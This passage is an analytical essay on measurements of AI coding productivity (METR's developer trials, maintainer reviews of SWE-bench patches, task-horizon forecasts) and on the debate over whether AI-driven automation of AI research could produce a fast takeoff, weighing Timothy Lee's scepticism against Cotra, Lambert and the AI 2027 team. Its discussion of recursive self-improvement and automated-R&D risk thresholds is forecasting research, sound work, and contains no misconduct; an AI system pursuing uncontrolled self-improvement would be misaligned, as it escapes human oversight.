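METR (2026) examined this difference in March 2026 using SWE-bench Verified, a test made from 500 real problems in open-source software. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, written by AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. METR divided the AI approval rates by 68%, so a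 model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests.

Some rejections were about style, but in other cases the patch broke other code or failed to fix the problem. The models had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and says the finding makes the slowdown "slightly less surprising". METR also found weaker evidence that the gap was widening, but this disappeared when it kept only models that had been the best at their release.

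In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried six newer models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### Measurements since the trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and explained why they didn't trust them. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown. For the new developers, the estimated saving was 4%, with an interval from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown.

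The main problem was that more developers now refused to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks hides the largest time savings. Time was also harder to record, since some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

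METR therefore thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup, and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), shows how much the missing people and tasks could matter. The overall speedup in the data is about 6%, but it rises to about 20% under assumptions the analyst deliberately chose to favour high speedups. Even with these problems, the new data suggest that the 19% slowdown describes only early-2025 tools.

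Three days after METR's update, Lee (2026) concluded in *Sorry skeptics, AI really is changing the programming profession* that AI was making programmers more productive, although people still had to make the big design decisions, write detailed instructions and check the code. He had talked to more than a dozen programmers and managers. One of his examples is a manager of 20 programmers who estimated that their productivity had more than doubled, based on the number of code changes they submitted each month. The free part of the article doesn't mention METR's trial, which gives two reasons to discount that estimate: AI can increase the number of changes without an equal increase in useful work, and people can badly misjudge their own speed. Lee and METR still agree on the direction of change.

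Self-reported gains have remained much higher than measured ones. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI let them do tasks three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work were only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). People use AI for extras such as an interactive dashboard, which would have taken a long time by hand but may not matter much to the project. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

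A METR researcher also had an AI model estimate how long seven colleagues' work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would have taken without it. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long, which METR (2026) treats as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

Not every recent experiment shows a gain. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) found that a coding agent did not help robotics developers finish more tasks or finish them faster, and that their inexperience with agents was a major factor.

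METR has since tried a design that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back the work that suited AI best. But the pilot compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

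## What Lee concludes about AI timelines

Lee expects AI to keep improving quickly, but he has argued against a fast takeoff, meaning a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. He put this most plainly in *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress*, published on 1 May 2025, a month after AI 2027 was published. AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and transform the world within about three years. By September 2027 in the scenario, an AI called Agent-4 is a superhuman AI researcher and makes a year's worth of breakthroughs every week, according to *The Trajectory*, a digest of AI forecasts. Lee (2025) "did not find these predictions convincing", and he wrote in his subtitle that there would be no fast takeoff in 2027.

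Lee recommended three articles instead of writing a full analysis, and named them only in the part for paying subscribers. The disagreement was somewhat narrower than it sounds. The AI 2027 team has since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were later, so they too gave the scenario's timing less than even odds.

### Lee's reasons for expecting slower change

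In September 2025, Lee reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligent AI. In his review, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI, he calls people who think such AI is too far away to worry about "too complacent". He doesn't know when AI will surpass human intelligence, but he expects enough progress over the next decade that people should start taking the question seriously.

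Lee disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how fast greater intelligence would change the physical world. In their book, they guess that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee thinks living things, wars and elections are too complex for anyone to predict without trying things out, however clever they are. A smarter scientist can choose better experiments but still has to wait for the results, so time and resources often limit progress more than intelligence does.

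This argument is stronger for biology than for AI research. An AI experiment is usually a training run, and software agents can start many of them and read the results without touching anything physical. The runs still need time and scarce chips, so the limit Lee describes remains.

Lee also expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, with rival companies catching up within a few months. That is a reason to doubt that one AI would gain a decisive lead, but not much of a reason to doubt a fast takeoff, because several companies could speed up together.

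In March 2026 Lee drew a lesson from self-driving cars. The writer Ryan Avent had bet him in 2010 that Avent's newborn daughter would never need a driver's licence, and Lee won $500. He had expected regulation to hold the cars back. In their episode notes for *AI Summer*, Lee and Ball write that Waymo was slowed more by logistics and a "long tail of edge cases", the many rare situations that a car has to handle. They compare Google's early demonstrations, which convinced people that human-level driving was close, with ChatGPT's, which convinced people that human-level intelligence was close. They add that companies then have to build data centres, and that large organisations are slow to reorganise around new tools.

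The practical obstacles mainly affect how soon AI changes the wider economy. AI 2027 begins inside an AI company, where the chips are already available and staff adopt new models first, so slow adoption elsewhere would not stop it. Rare cases are a more serious problem for the scenario, because if automated researchers regularly run into situations they can't handle, people have to stay involved, and research can go only as fast as those people can work.

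Lee had made a similar point about programming in a February 2026 episode with his co-host Dean Ball. Ball said coding agents could reliably do almost anything a person can do on a computer. Lee was more cautious, because users still supplied crucial guidance on how to structure the software and the models struggled to plan over long periods. Ball expected AI to speed up AI research significantly but doubted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

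### The forecast of April 2026

Lee's only dated forecast from METR's chart is conditional. If task length keeps doubling every six or seven months, Lee writes, models should complete week-long tasks (40 hours of human work) in 2027 and month-long tasks (160 hours) in 2028. With a starting horizon h₀ and a doubling time of D months, a model reaches a horizon of H after

D × log₂(H / h₀) months.

Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching 40 hours from there would take 1.74 doublings, and reaching 160 hours would take 3.74.

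| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling time | 40-hour tasks | 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 7 months | February 2027 | April 2028 |
| 12 hours | 6 months | December 2026 | December 2027 |
| 12 hours | 3.6 months | August 2026 | March 2027 |
| 5 hours | 7 months | November 2027 | January 2029 |

Lee's dates match a seven-month doubling time. The last row starts from the lower end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which delays both dates by about nine months. An error in the doubling time shifts later dates more than earlier ones. Shortening it from 7 months to 3.6 brings the date for week-long tasks forward by six months and the date for month-long tasks forward by 13.

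METR's latest, faster rate fits what happened. GPT-6 Astra, with its week-long horizon, was in use by mid-September. Month-long tasks are two doublings beyond that, so they would arrive around April 2027 at the current rate. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, they would arrive around November 2027, before the year Lee gave.

Lee's colleague Kai Williams also made a forecast that turned out too low. In the newsletter's predictions for 2026, Williams gave a 55% chance that AI would complete 20-hour software tasks by the end of the year, as *The Trajectory* reports. The best published horizon at the start of 2026 was just under five hours, so reaching 20 hours required about two doublings in a year, close to the long-run trend. GPT-6 Astra reached twice the forecast length months before the end of the year. Cotra made her forecasts for the year in mid-January, and by early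 March she thought the ones for software engineering were "much too conservative".

In the same set of predictions, Lee gave 90% odds that US economic growth would stay below 3.5% in 2026, which *The Trajectory* presents as a challenge to the idea of a fast takeoff. This is a weak test because US growth has rarely exceeded 3.5% this century, so someone who ignored AI might have given similar odds. AI could also speed up research inside a few companies for a year or more before the effect appeared in national output.

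### From longer tasks to a fast takeoff

Predicting a takeoff from a chart of task lengths requires four additional premises, and Lee treats them differently.

| Premise | Lee's position |
|---|---|
| Time horizons keep growing exponentially | Assumes it for his forecast, without endorsing it |
| The gains carry over to real research work | Doubts it |
| Automated research makes AI progress faster | Accepts that AI makes programmers more productive; leaves the effect on AI research open |
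| The speed-up compounds, with better AI producing still faster research | Rejected a fast takeoff in 2027; otherwise leaves it open |

Lee can accept that AI will complete month-long tasks in 2028 and still expect no takeoff, because he doubts that success on well-defined, checkable tasks means success at research. The weak results on judgment in METR's November update and the slowdown in the 2025 trial support his view. In METR's January note (2026), a researcher also complained that many people draw conclusions from the chart that the evidence doesn't fully support.

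Researchers can look inside an AI company, without relying on the chart, to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR did so in the autumn of 2026.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these details and the main results. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

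METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

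When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, they could also distort the change in pace.

METR's chart shows no clear change in pace since October 2025. The latest doubling time is about half the seven months Lee used, but Kwa and colleagues had already found a similarly fast rate for models released from 2024 onward. This comparison is rough because the earlier figure rests on few models and METR has since changed its tasks. The chart also tracks the best models from any company, whereas the doubling in pace is specific to Anthropic.

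METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, while other causes probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. According to METR, much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together.

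The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises another finding that matters for a takeoff: METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.)

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

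This is much better evidence that AI is speeding up AI research than anything available in May 2025. It does less to answer Lee's doubt about messy work, because the headline estimate covers well-specified tasks. But if AI has made Anthropic's models improve faster, that would mean the gains carry over at least partly from tidy exercises to research, with people still supplying some of the judgment.

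### How Cotra gets from twice to ten times

Cotra is employed by METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The day after the assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress implies a far larger boost to the researchers.

In Cotra's calculation, models improve through more computing power for training and through better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve more than twice as fast as before for overall progress to double. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth, they must improve three times as fast, because overall progress was 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and with computing power still contributing 0.5, algorithms must contribute 1.5 to reach 2. If they used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as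 fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work (L) and computing power for experiments (K). Cotra assumes that they matter about equally:

rate of improvement = A × L^½ × K^½, where A is a constant.

With K fixed, making the rate two to three times as high takes four to nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates about ten times as much, though she says the figure could be substantially higher or lower. She means that every researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, including the reading and thinking. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because people in a large team get in each other's way.

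Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, which Cotra says fits surprisingly well. The match is weak evidence, since the developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that work and computing power matter equally. With an exponent of 0.5 on each, Cotra's equation implies that researchers need a roughly 6-fold boost to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. They would need less than a 4-fold boost if the exponent on their work were 0.7, and about a 21-fold boost if it were 0.3.

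Cotra then considers how these gains could compound, since better models make researchers faster, which in turn produces better models. If this continues, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But the equation that makes today's boost look so large also implies that the next one would have a limited effect. Suppose algorithms used to supply half of progress and researchers are now nine times as fast, which gives the doubling METR found. Making them ten times faster again would multiply the rate of algorithmic improvement by the square root of ten, about 3.2, and raise overall progress from 2 times the old rate to about 5. That would still be an enormous acceleration, but it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress will keep accelerating only if each gain in AI ability speeds up research by more than enough to offset that difficulty,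 and one year's doubling in pace isn't enough evidence to tell whether it will.

The team behind AI 2027 reached a similar conclusion to Cotra's. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of their scenario. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines on the team, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The team defines this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The whole team now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress.

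### The case for a slower course

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, took a moderate view seven weeks before METR's assessment. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI but much of the benefit is lost. He thinks the research that companies can automate is too narrow to speed up overall progress massively when each further improvement costs exponentially more. Adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns, and AI can do little about shortages of resources or company politics. Automating AI research may therefore do more to sustain the pace of progress than to accelerate it dramatically.

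Lambert expects AI to soon make designing and running experiments ten times faster. He doesn't expect the same for forming hypotheses and building intuition, because people still have to understand what the results mean. If researchers split their time equally between the two kinds of work (an invented figure), they would work 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast overall. Even if designing and running experiments took no time, they would only work twice as fast. Cotra's tenfold boost covers all of a researcher's work, so she and Lambert differ mainly on how much of that work AI can speed up.

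Other specialists also thought a boost that large was years away. Lambert reports that guests on a recent podcast estimated when AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said about two years, and Charlie O'Neill said five to ten years. If Cotra is right, Anthropic has already roughly reached that point.

Lambert also warned that the large AI companies might have seen undisclosed breakthroughs, which could change his mind. METR saw private evidence and found no strong diminishing returns, which counts against his view. Because of the redactions, readers can't tell whether METR saw new kinds of breakthrough or the effects of running thousands of agents, which Lambert had already taken into account.

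The forum post *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) quantifies a doubt close to Lee's own. It adapts the AI 2027 team's model by separating two kinds of research judgment. One is knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, which later runs can check. The other is knowing whether a good test score reflects real value, which is much harder to check. When both improve quickly, the model predicts that AI will outperform top experts in June 2027. When the hard-to-check kind improves at a sixth of that speed, the date moves to February 2029. The slower speed is assumed, not measured. In this model, slow progress on judgment delays a takeoff by 20 months but does not prevent it.

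Even some people who take the possibility of an AI takeoff very seriously think the reaction to METR's report went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Lee's position since April 2026

Lee restated part of his view in July 2026 in *Why AI might not replace us after all*, a podcast debate with the journalists Matthew Yglesias and Jerusalem Demsas. Yglesias expected AI to eliminate much white-collar work, while Lee and Demsas thought people had enough time to adapt. Yglesias writes in his newsletter, Slow Boring, that they expect work to change gradually, at roughly its usual pace. Most jobs combine many tasks, so when AI takes over some of them, people spend more time on the rest, and customers will often pay more to deal with a person.

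That debate was about jobs and took place more than three months before METR's assessment. Employment can change gradually while progress inside AI companies is very fast, at least for a while. Lee has no known response to METR's assessment or to Cotra's argument, so it is unclear whether he still rules out a fast takeoff in 2027.
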